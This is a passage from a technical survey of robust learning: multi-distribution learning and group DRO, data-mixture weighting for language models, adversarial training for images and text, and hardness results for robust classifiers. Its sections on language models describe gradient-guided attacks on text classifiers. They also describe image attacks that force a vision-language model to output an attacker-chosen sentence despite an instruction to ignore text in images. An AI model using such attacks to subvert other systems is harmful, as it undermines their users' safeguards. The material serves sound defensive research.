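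The result settled open problems that Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao had posed that summer in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023). In particular, it showed that a learner limited to an ERM oracle doesn't need more data. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reached nearly the same sample size, but its algorithm takes exponential time even with the oracle.

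Extra groups can sometimes require many more samples, though. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies an easier kind of data, in which one classifier in H is the best possible on every group and each label is wrong with a probability below 1/2 by a fixed margin. A single group then needs only about d/ε samples, but k groups need about d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε). With d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 100,000 samples and the second adds 500,000. The learner needs the extra samples to confirm on each group that its classifier is close to optimal. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however good the classifier is.

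### Why one fixed classifier is hard to find

A randomized predictor can give the same patient two different answers on two visits. Drawing one classifier from the mixture and keeping it prevents this, but Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) show in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* that it can greatly increase the error on the worst-off group. Suppose the true label of k inputs x₁, ..., x_k is always 1, and group i consists only of xᵢ. Let classifier hᵢ be wrong on xᵢ and right everywhere else. Drawing a classifier at random for each prediction gives every group an error of 1/k, or 2% for 50 groups. If we keep a single classifier instead, one group has an error of 100%.

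A majority vote among the classifiers would solve this example, but the general problem is hard. Larsen and colleagues prove that, unless NP = BPP, every learner that returns a deterministic classifier with worst-group error at most OPT + ε needs more than polynomial time, either to train the classifier or to evaluate it. BPP is the class of problems that some randomized algorithm solves in polynomial time with probability at least 2/3 on every input, and most experts think it contains no NP-hard problems. The result holds even when ERM is easy and the learner knows all k distributions exactly, and it also covers classifiers outside H.

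The proof starts from discrepancy minimization. The input is an n × n table of zeros and ones, and the task is to give each column a sign, +1 or −1, so that in every row the signs of the columns containing a one sum to nearly zero. For some tables, there is a choice of signs that makes all of these sums exactly zero. For others, every choice leaves some row with a sum of at least c√n in absolute value, where c is a fixed constant. It is NP-hard to tell these two kinds of table apart.

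We can turn a table into a learning problem by choosing n inputs, one for each column, that H can label in every possible way. Each row becomes two groups. Both are uniform over the inputs where the row has a one, but every label is +1 in the first group and −1 in the second. A classifier assigns a sign to each of the n inputs. If the signs at a row's m ones sum to s, the classifier's error on the worse of that row's two groups is 1/2 + |s|/(2m). When the signs cancel, its error is 1/2 on both groups.

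With three inputs a, b and c and the rows {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, any classifier gives two of the inputs the same label, and it is always wrong on the group that gives those two the opposite label. With four inputs and the rows {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} and {a, d}, alternating labels cancel in every row because each row contains one input with each label. Checking whether some labeling cancels in every row is easy for rows of two but NP-hard for longer rows.

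If signs that cancel exactly exist, OPT is 1/2, and the supposed fast learner must return a classifier with worst-group error at most 1/2 + ε. If they don't, every classifier has an error of at least 1/2 + c/(2√n) on some group. When ε is less than c/(2√n), we can tell the two kinds of table apart by computing the worst-group error of the classifier the learner returns, so a fast learner would solve an NP-hard problem. This difficulty doesn't arise for a randomized predictor, because a fair coin has an error of exactly 1/2 on every group of every table.

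The difficulty grows with the smallest of d, k and 1/ε, so the theorem does not rule out anything when there are five groups. It also applies only when some error is unavoidable. If one classifier in H is right on every group, fast learners with deterministic output exist.

### When the groups agree about labels

In the hard construction, each row's two groups give the same input opposite labels. Larsen and colleagues show that the hardness disappears under covariate shift, where every group labels a given input by the same rule, random or not. Their method runs any randomized learner to get a mixture of classifiers, then draws about 1/ε² more samples from each group. If an input appears often enough for its labels to clearly favor one side, the method assigns it the majority label. For each remaining input, it draws one classifier from the mixture and permanently uses that classifier's label.

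In the example with k inputs, every label observed in the second step is 1, so the method gets every input right. Without this step, independent draws would get all 50 groups right only about 36% of the time. The inputs that remain after this step are either rare or close to a coin flip in every group, so no single choice of label changes any group's error by much. The independent choices then average out for all k groups at once. The method needs about k/ε² extra samples, or 20,000 in the running example. A short hash function can generate the choices on demand, so the method doesn't have to store one for every possible input. The proof assumes finitely many possible inputs, which is true of anything a computer stores.

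Whether labels are consistent across real groups depends on what information the input includes. Two hospitals with different coding habits may attach different outcomes to identical records. Adding the group's name to the input makes the labels consistent by definition, which removes the hardness whenever the group is known at prediction time. Labels are also automatically consistent when the groups are parts of one population and the input determines membership, as with patients over 70 or smokers under 40.

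Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, treats that last case with groups that may overlap and be infinite in number. On every group, the predictor's error must be close to that of the best classifier for that group. About (d_G + d_H)/ε² samples suffice, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the classifiers. The predictor can be deterministic if the inputs have a computable order. But ε bounds the excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population. Keeping the excess error within 0.05 on every group that makes up 10% of the population therefore requires ε = 0.005, which takes about 100 times as many samples as ε = 0.05.

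The computational requirement is larger. For a combined dimension of 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the bound on oracle calls is about 160 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each call also optimizes jointly over groups and classifiers, which can be NP-hard even when optimizing over either alone takes linear time. If every input belongs to at most k groups and a program can list them, Okoroafor's method needs only ordinary ERM and at most 2k/ε calls, which is 2,000 for k = 50 and the same ε. For a single input distribution, *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) gives a simpler method that divides the input space into pieces of small probability and draws one predictor at random to use throughout each piece.

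### Group DRO on neural networks

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the game to deep learning. The weights follow the same exponential rule, but the learner takes a single gradient step on the weighted loss in each round instead of solving ERM. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, combines birds with land or water backgrounds. A network trained for average accuracy can do well by relying on the background, but it then fails on the few waterbirds shown on land. The paper stresses that regularization matters for worst-case performance, since group weights, like example weights, have no effect on a network that fits all its training data.

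The proof does not bound the worst-case risk of a neural network trained this way. Its first inequality concerns the average over all rounds, but people deploy only the network from the end of training. Its second inequality requires hᵗ to be the best response to the current weights, which a gradient step on a non-convex loss does not guarantee. As with CVaR, people can still measure the worst-case risk after training. With 1,000 fresh examples from each of 50 groups, a standard bound implies that with 95% probability every group's true error is at most about 0.06 above its measured error, which gives a certificate for every mixture of the 50 groups.

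*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) applies several variants of group DRO to fine-tuning BERT-type language models, grouping sentences by the demographic terms they contain. For data without group labels, one of the older variants it tests infers six groups from the model's own representations. A certificate would then cover mixtures of those inferred groups, which may not match the groups people care about.

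Retraining only the final layer takes less computation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trains a network by ordinary ERM without group labels, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The idea is that ERM learns features of both the bird and the background but puts too much weight on the background. Only the small dataset needs group labels. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the refit as logistic regression, which is a convex problem.

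The convex guarantees therefore apply, but only relative to the frozen features. If the earlier layers discard the information that distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird, no final layer can recover it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer, and that refitting on selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The word "sufficient" in the 2022 title was therefore probably too strong.

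### Setting data weights for language models

The training text of a language model comes from several domains, such as websites, books and code. *DoReMi* (2023) uses group DRO to decide how much of each to use, with the domains as groups. It first trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, against an adversary that sets the domain weights to maximise the proxy's excess loss, meaning its loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. With raw losses, the adversary would favour text that is hard for any model to predict. The domain weights, averaged over the proxy's training, set the mixture for the large model, which then trains in the ordinary way.

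The experiments used proxies of 70 million to 1 billion parameters to set the domain weights for a model with 8 billion. The 280-million-parameter proxy worked best, and the large model beat the baseline mixture in all 22 domains. With proxies of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, the large model still reached the baseline's accuracy almost twice as fast. If all the models train on the same amount of text, two extra runs at 280 million parameters add about 7% to the compute of the main run, far less than such a speedup saves.

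None of the theory covers the large model. The game involves only the proxy, whose loss is not convex, and the evidence that weights chosen with a small model suit a larger one is empirical. That evidence has limits, since the 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse than the 280-million one despite being closer in size to the target. The suspected cause is the group DRO optimizer, which may get worse at larger scale. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out that large models usually see each text once, so the loss signals are noisy and the weights swing widely. Getting a stable mixture may take a large part of the corpus.

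Later methods still use small models but often drop the adversary. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), some compare mixtures on small models and apply the ranking to large ones, while others fit a formula that predicts performance from the domain weights. These methods optimize the mixture for a chosen target rather than for the worst domain.

### Groups defined by difficulty

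*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) applies the game to training on mathematics problems. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The baseline, an algorithm called GRPO, treats all problems alike and samples four solutions for each. The new method sorts problems into ten groups, without manual labeling, by how often the current model solves them within eight tries, and it updates the groups as the model improves.

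The paper tests two adversaries separately. One gives more weight to groups with a high recent loss. The other keeps the average at four solutions per problem but spends more of them on groups where the training signal is noisy. If the noise were known, the best number of solutions would be proportional to the square root of its variance. The models were Qwen3 base models, trained on about 14,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in at least one of eight tries, at each run's best checkpoint:

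| Model size | GRPO | Reweighted problems | Reallocated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 points, a relative improvement of 9 to 13%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage of each training step that handles the weights took 0.04 seconds originally, 0.36 seconds with the first adversary and 0.45 seconds with the second. This adds five to seven minutes over 1,000 steps, and other parts of training also slow down.

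These results are averages over benchmarks, and the test of worst-group accuracy was smaller. On the MATH benchmark, the new reweighting raised first-try accuracy on the worst group to 39.6%, from 33.9% with GRPO. A simpler form of group DRO with fixed problem classes reached 37.7%.

The formal guarantee is weak. It requires convex, bounded losses, which language models don't have. Even if those conditions held, training with exponential weights minimizes a smoothed version of the worst-group loss, which can exceed the true one by log(B)/η for B groups and step size η. With ten groups and the experiments' step size of 0.65, that is about 3.5, far too loose to be useful when rewards range from −1 to 1. The groups also change during training, so a theorem about a fixed set of k distributions doesn't apply.

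The adversary also behaved differently from a worst-case adversary. Early in training, it put its weight on problems that the model solved more often than the typical problem in the data, instead of on those it never solved. Panaganti and colleagues call this the learnable frontier. This is a sensible way to teach and may well explain the gains, but it makes the method closer to an automatic curriculum than to a way of protecting the worst-off group. They did not test systematically for distribution shift, which they leave to later work.

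### What theory can prove about non-convex models

The strongest guarantee for a non-convex model in this setting covers a single neuron. Cao and colleagues study predictors of the form σ(w·x), where w is a vector of d weights and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. There are K groups, and an adversary may have corrupted the labels arbitrarily. Let w* be the weights that minimize the worst-case squared loss, and let OPTₘ be the loss of w* on its worst group. With high probability, the algorithm returns weights ŵ that satisfy

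$$\|\hat{w} - w^*\|^2\ \le\ C\cdot \mathrm{OPT}_m + \varepsilon$$

for a universal constant C greater than 1. Since the two weight vectors are close, the loss of ŵ on every group is at most a constant multiple of OPTₘ plus a term of order ε. A stationary point would not be enough for this, because even without groups a neuron can have stationary points that predict badly.

The theorem assumes that very large input values are exponentially rare in every group. It also assumes that the inputs vary in all directions, including among the points that lie clearly on the neuron's positive side, for every possible choice of w. Bell-shaped distributions and many other well-behaved ones meet these assumptions, but real images and text can't be expected to. Without any such assumption, getting within a constant factor of the best loss is NP-hard, even for one group.

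The algorithm needs about Kd/ε² samples, which is 20 million for d = 1,000, K = 50 and ε = 0.05. It takes at most about √K/ε iterations, or 140 in this example (both figures ignore constants and logarithms). Removing the factor C is computationally impractical, because even with one group and Gaussian inputs, getting within ε of the best loss takes time that grows as d raised to a power of 1/ε.

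## Adversarial training

The DRO adversaries discussed so far could only change how often training examples occur. Adversarial training uses an adversary that changes the examples themselves, for instance by slightly altering a photograph's pixels. The uncertainty set then includes inputs that are not in the training data. Finding the worst such input for a neural network is hard, so in practice nearly everyone uses a good guess instead.

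### Moving probability mass

Picture the training distribution P as heaps of earth, one at each example, and another distribution Q as heaps of the same total weight in other places. A transport plan M states how much earth goes from each place to each other place. If moving one unit from z to z′ costs c(z, z′), the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,Q) \;=\; \min_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

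Let P have half its mass at 0 and half at 10, let Q have half at 1 and half at 10, and let the transport cost be the squared distance. The optimal plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 and leaves the mass at 10 in place, for a total cost of 0.5. Moving the mass at 0 to 10 and the mass at 10 to 1 would have a total cost of 90.5. No reweighting of P could produce Q, because P has no mass at 1.

A limit on this distance gives the adversary a budget to share among the examples. With a budget of 0.01, the adversary can move every example by 0.1, or move 1% of them by 1 and leave the rest alone. The ∞-Wasserstein distance instead measures a plan by its longest move. If that distance is at most ρ, no example moves further than ρ, and what the adversary does to one example has no effect on what is possible with another. The worst case therefore splits into a separate problem for each example:

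$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) point out in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* that choosing θ to minimize the right-hand side is adversarial training. Only the input can change, because changing a label has infinite cost. The objective therefore assumes that a change of size ρ never alters the correct label. For images, the size of δ is usually the largest change to any pixel. A common limit is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

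### A guarantee for small shifts

The inner maximum is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this problem by using smooth networks and charging the adversary for movement instead of limiting it. They replace the loss on each example z₀ with

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) \;=\; \max_{z}\ \big\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

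where γ is the price of moving. Take c to be half the squared distance, and suppose the slope of the loss in the input changes at a rate of at most L. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L, while the penalty curves downwards by γ. If γ exceeds L, the difference is concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly.

For example, let the loss increase by u + u² when the input moves by u, so that L is 2. With γ = 4, the adversary maximizes u − u² by moving the input by 0.5, for a gain of 0.25. With γ = 2.2, the best move is 5 and the gain is 2.5. At γ = 2 or below, there is no best move because moving further always increases the gain.

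The condition on γ also limits how far the examples can move. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved. If the slope never exceeds G, the distance is at most G/γ, which is less than G/L. With G = 1 and L = 20, every example moves less than 0.05. The method is therefore tractable only for small shifts, which is why Wang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for large perturbations.

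Within that range, the method comes with guarantees. For a loss that is not convex in θ, it reaches an ε-stationary point of the penalized objective in about 1/ε⁴ steps, the usual rate for non-convex training. It also gives a certificate, because for every price γ

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]$$

and the best γ makes the two sides equal. If γ is 4 and the average of φ is 0.25, the worst-case risk is at most 0.29 for ρ = 0.01, but the bound rises to 2.25 for ρ = 0.5. A lower γ might tighten the second bound, but below L the inner problem may no longer be concave, and then gradient ascent may underestimate φ. With a margin for sampling error, the certificate also covers the distribution that the training data came from.

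Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM in a simple implementation. Knowing L for a deep network is the harder requirement. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature of the loss at each training example, which gives useful evidence but does not prove that the loss is smooth at every point the adversary could reach.

Wang and colleagues remove the restriction to small ρ by replacing the worst loss in the ball around each example with a soft maximum over random points in it:

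$$\eta\,\log\ \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\ell(\theta;z')/\eta}\big]$$

The soft maximum approaches the true maximum as η shrinks to zero. For convex losses, the algorithm gets within ε of the optimum with about 1/ε² samples; for non-convex losses, it needs about 1/ε⁴ to reach a stationary point. But the soft maximum can be far below the true maximum. If the loss is 1 on a millionth of the ball and 0 elsewhere, the true maximum is 1, but the soft maximum is about 0.002 for η = 0.1 and 0.31 for η = 0.05. Estimating the second value takes on the order of a million random points, because a much smaller sample would probably miss the bad region. A low value of this objective therefore does not guarantee that the model is robust to the worst perturbation.

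### Projected gradient descent

Most people who train robust networks use a simpler method with no guarantee. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks for a bad perturbation by taking K small steps that increase the loss:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
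4. Cut back any pixel that has moved too far, and return to step 2 until K steps are complete.
5. Update the network's parameters using the loss on the perturbed input.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the rule

$$\delta \ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\big)$$

where proj is the cutting back in step 4. Each attack step needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back, and the parameter update needs another pair. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training, or 11 times as many for the usual K = 10. The arithmetic comes to slightly less, because an attack step can skip the gradients for the parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of a training iteration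 with a 10-step attack at 9 times the ordinary cost.

PGD gives no certificate because the loss is not concave in the input, so the search may stop at a local maximum. Training therefore minimizes only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. This bound can fall because the network has become robust or because the search has become worse at finding the perturbations that still fool the network.

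### Cheaper attacks and sudden collapse

Taking a single large attack step saves time because each update needs only two pairs of passes. However, single-step training often works for a while and then fails abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, yet the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training.

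Pan repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Across the 100 batches that contained the collapse, accuracy under the 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The single-step attack no longer produced damaging perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under a three-step attack was just as misleading, rising to 86% during the collapse.

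The training loss was not a useful warning sign of the collapse. Pan measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69 to 77%. Because the loss is nearly flat along this line, gradient descent has almost no tendency to move the weights back. The running average stayed robust throughout, so Pan resets the weights to that average whenever robustness on validation images drops by more than 8 points.

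The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The scores for the other methods come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares over twenty low-compute methods on identical architectures without extra training data. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets with more classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
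|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |
| Plain single-step | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| NuAT (single-step) | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| LIET (single-step) | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| Pan's method | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |

A run of Pan's method took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest faster methods and about 2 hours for PGD. Faster training can match multi-step training on small networks. But weight averaging alone adds about 6 points to PGD's score on CIFAR-10, so comparing the faster methods with unaveraged PGD would greatly overstate their performance. The scores also don't reflect collapses during training, because the protocol keeps each run's best checkpoint on validation data. NuAT's scores show that settings don't transfer well between datasets.

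The remedy can fail. Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, but the true collapse rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. In another run, robustness on the test images disappeared while the validation score stayed high, so a rule based on that score would not have triggered.

Larger perturbations cause more failures. Free adversarial training saves time by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the parameters. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 28% at 12/255, but exactly 0% at 16/255. N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds more random noise, still reached 19% at 16/255.

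### The best image classifiers

Larger networks and far more data raise these scores considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024. The best model on CIFAR-10 has an empirical robust accuracy of 75.28% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The best on ImageNet reaches 62.12%, but at a smaller limit of 4/255. Like all empirical scores, these are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

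Bunzel also measures how much accuracy these models lose on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 record holder gets 93.6% of them right, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and the ImageNet record holder gets 78.8%, 12.2 points below. Across all the robust models, the average gap is 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet. Comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture reduces these average gaps to 7.6 and 8.5 points, so part of the difference comes from using weaker architectures.

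RobustBench does not list training compute, but Bartoldson and colleagues report it for an earlier CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%. Training their network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images from generative models. They estimate that training the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama took about 4 × 10²² operations, only about 40 times as many, although CIFAR-10 is often considered a toy problem. The current record holder has the same architecture and adds a modification after training, so it probably required similar compute.

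To find out what more compute would achieve, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images and fitted the robust loss with the formula

$$L(N,D) \;=\; \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fit led to better choices of model size. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about 1 point with the same training compute.

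The constant E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. With perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human accuracy, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors of the time. This extrapolates a billion-fold beyond the record run for one family of networks, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the estimate is strong evidence that scaling up the existing method is not a practical way to solve even CIFAR-10.

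Part of the remaining error comes from the uncertainty set, which wrongly assumes that every small change preserves an image's label. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the 73.71% network got wrong and judged 727 to be invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or made it look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The panel was small, but the result suggests that a perfect score at 8/255 would require giving some images a label that people would call wrong.

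### More data without adversarial training

Ordinary training on more data also helps a little, at least against milder changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most had no adversarial training. The six kinds of attack included random changes, geometric masks, common corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. None of the attacks used the model's gradients or limited how much an image could change.

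Attack success fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. At that rate, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower it by about 13 points, from roughly 36% to 23%, and reaching 10% would take another ten-thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger drop of 13.4 points, but models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so neither figure isolates the effect of one factor. Data quality probably matters too, since the most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as much data.

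These results provide little evidence about worst-case changes within a small ball, because the attacks did not search for the changes that each model handled worst. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered by geometric masks. The networks learned to handle new mask shapes but not new colors. So training on one kind of perturbation can leave a model vulnerable to a closely related one.

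### The cost for language models

An adversary attacks a text classifier by changing words instead of pixels, so it must search over discrete symbols. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the computation needed to defend against such attacks grows with model size. The data came from public experiments by Howe and colleagues on Pythia language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before looking at the outcomes.

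The main task was spam detection, with eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters and two runs per size. In each round of training, a gradient-guided attack altered 200 training examples, and the model then trained on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Canale counted the total compute used for attacks and training until the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time at two evaluations in a row. Accuracy on clean text had to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

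All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its defense took about 33 times as much compute. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to size for these models, so the defense's share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49, although for one of them the interval was too wide to show that this share falls with model size.

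The choice of training attack made a big difference. When the models trained against a weaker attack based on random changes, no model of any size reached the target against the stronger attack. The lowest success rates were between 15 and 35%. The measurements therefore show how much computation is needed for robustness to an attack that the defender already has and can train on.

The exponent may also be too low. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attack strengthened more slowly for small models. Canale suspects that this inflated the compute used for small models and made compute appear to grow more slowly with model size. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a schedule, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The attacker's effort was also the same for every model size. In the original experiments, according to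 Canale, extra compute for the attack outpaced extra adversarial training. The result is therefore encouraging for narrow classifiers facing a known attack, but it doesn't show how much compute it would take to protect a general-purpose assistant.

### Spending compute at inference

A model can also use extra computation to reason at length before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning made language models more robust to many text attacks. The benefit was much smaller for attacked images, where attack success fell only from 46% to 39% even at the highest level of reasoning shown.

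McDonald and colleagues propose that extra inference compute helps mainly when the model has already learned to handle data resembling the attack. A model can't follow an instruction to ignore an attacker's text if the attack has distorted how it interprets the input. They tested this on three similar models that answer questions about images, one with no adversarial training, one with some and one with extensive training. An attacker with full access to each model altered an image to make the model produce a chosen sentence. They then added an instruction to disregard any text in the image, and measured how low a probability the model assigned to the attacker's sentence after 300 attack steps.

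On the most robust model, the instruction raised this measure from 12.4 to 21.1, where higher values mean a less successful attack. On the middle model, it rose only from 7.0 to 7.2. On the model without adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. The exact numbers are uncertain because each setting had only two repetitions, but other experiments show a similar pattern. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the team adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images. Against weaker attacks, which stay closer to ordinary data, inference compute also helps the less robust models.

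Longer reasoning thus seems to add to adversarial training instead of replacing it, and it provides no certificate either. Adversarial training requires extra computation only once, but a model that writes 2,048 tokens of reasoning before each answer requires it for every query, including those that nobody has attacked.

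## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be found efficiently

Even the best adversarially trained image classifiers fail on altered images that people still recognize. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is infeasible, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet. Human vision is evidence that robust classifiers do exist for photographs. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a shortage of data is often not the obstacle either, and they construct a learning problem where the obstacle is computation.

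Their argument about data starts from a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. A learner can measure each candidate's robust error, the share of training examples with a misclassified point within distance ε, and pick the candidate with the lowest. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If the best candidate has a robust error of 1% and an error of up to 5% is acceptable, a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates needs about 22,000 examples, ignoring constants. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, so no computer could check every candidate.

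### A difference hidden in a few directions

The hard problem has two classes of points in d-dimensional space, and both look like Gaussian noise. They are built from two distributions on a line. In a small example, A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like the standard Gaussian, yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. Their average fourth powers differ (1 for A, 3 for B). Distributions with more values can match the Gaussian on more powers, but matching m powers shrinks the gap between the values of A and B to about 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues let m grow with d and blur each value slightly.

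The two classes differ along k perpendicular directions, which are chosen at random and kept secret. Along each secret direction, points in class 0 follow A and points in class 1 follow B. In all other directions, both classes follow the bell curve. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify a point by checking whether its coordinates along them lie near values of A or of B. This classifier is robust because each secret direction adds to the distance between the classes. With 100 secret directions and the small example above, points from different classes are at least 0.73 × √100 = 7.3 apart before blurring. In principle, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find such a classifier.

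An SQ algorithm, which uses the data only through approximate averages, can't find the robust classifier efficiently. The average of any polynomial of degree up to m is the same for both classes and for pure noise. A query can detect a difference only if it targets something close to the secret directions, and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular candidates for these. Each query can reliably test only a tiny fraction of the candidates, so the algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are more precise than any polynomial-size dataset could make them. Adversarial training with PGD would fail here too, because it is essentially an SQ method: each update averages some function of single examples.

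So far, even ordinary learning is hard. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding a coordinate that is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. A learner can then find a linear classifier that separates the classes perfectly in polynomial time. But an adversary that can move points by slightly more than ρ can erase the difference in this coordinate, and then the learner can use only the hidden directions to tell the classes apart.

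The theorem doesn't cover algorithms outside the SQ framework, such as nearest-neighbor classification. Bubeck and colleagues expect those to fail as well, because a point's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions. As of 2018, the only problems with exponential SQ lower bounds that were known to have fast algorithms involved solving linear equations over finite fields, and this task does not.

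### Hiding the label with cryptography

Proving hardness against every polynomial-time algorithm requires an assumption. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. One class consists of random bits, and the other of bits computed from N that look random to anyone who doesn't know the primes. Telling the classes apart efficiently would violate the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that nobody can efficiently recognize squares modulo N without knowing its factors.

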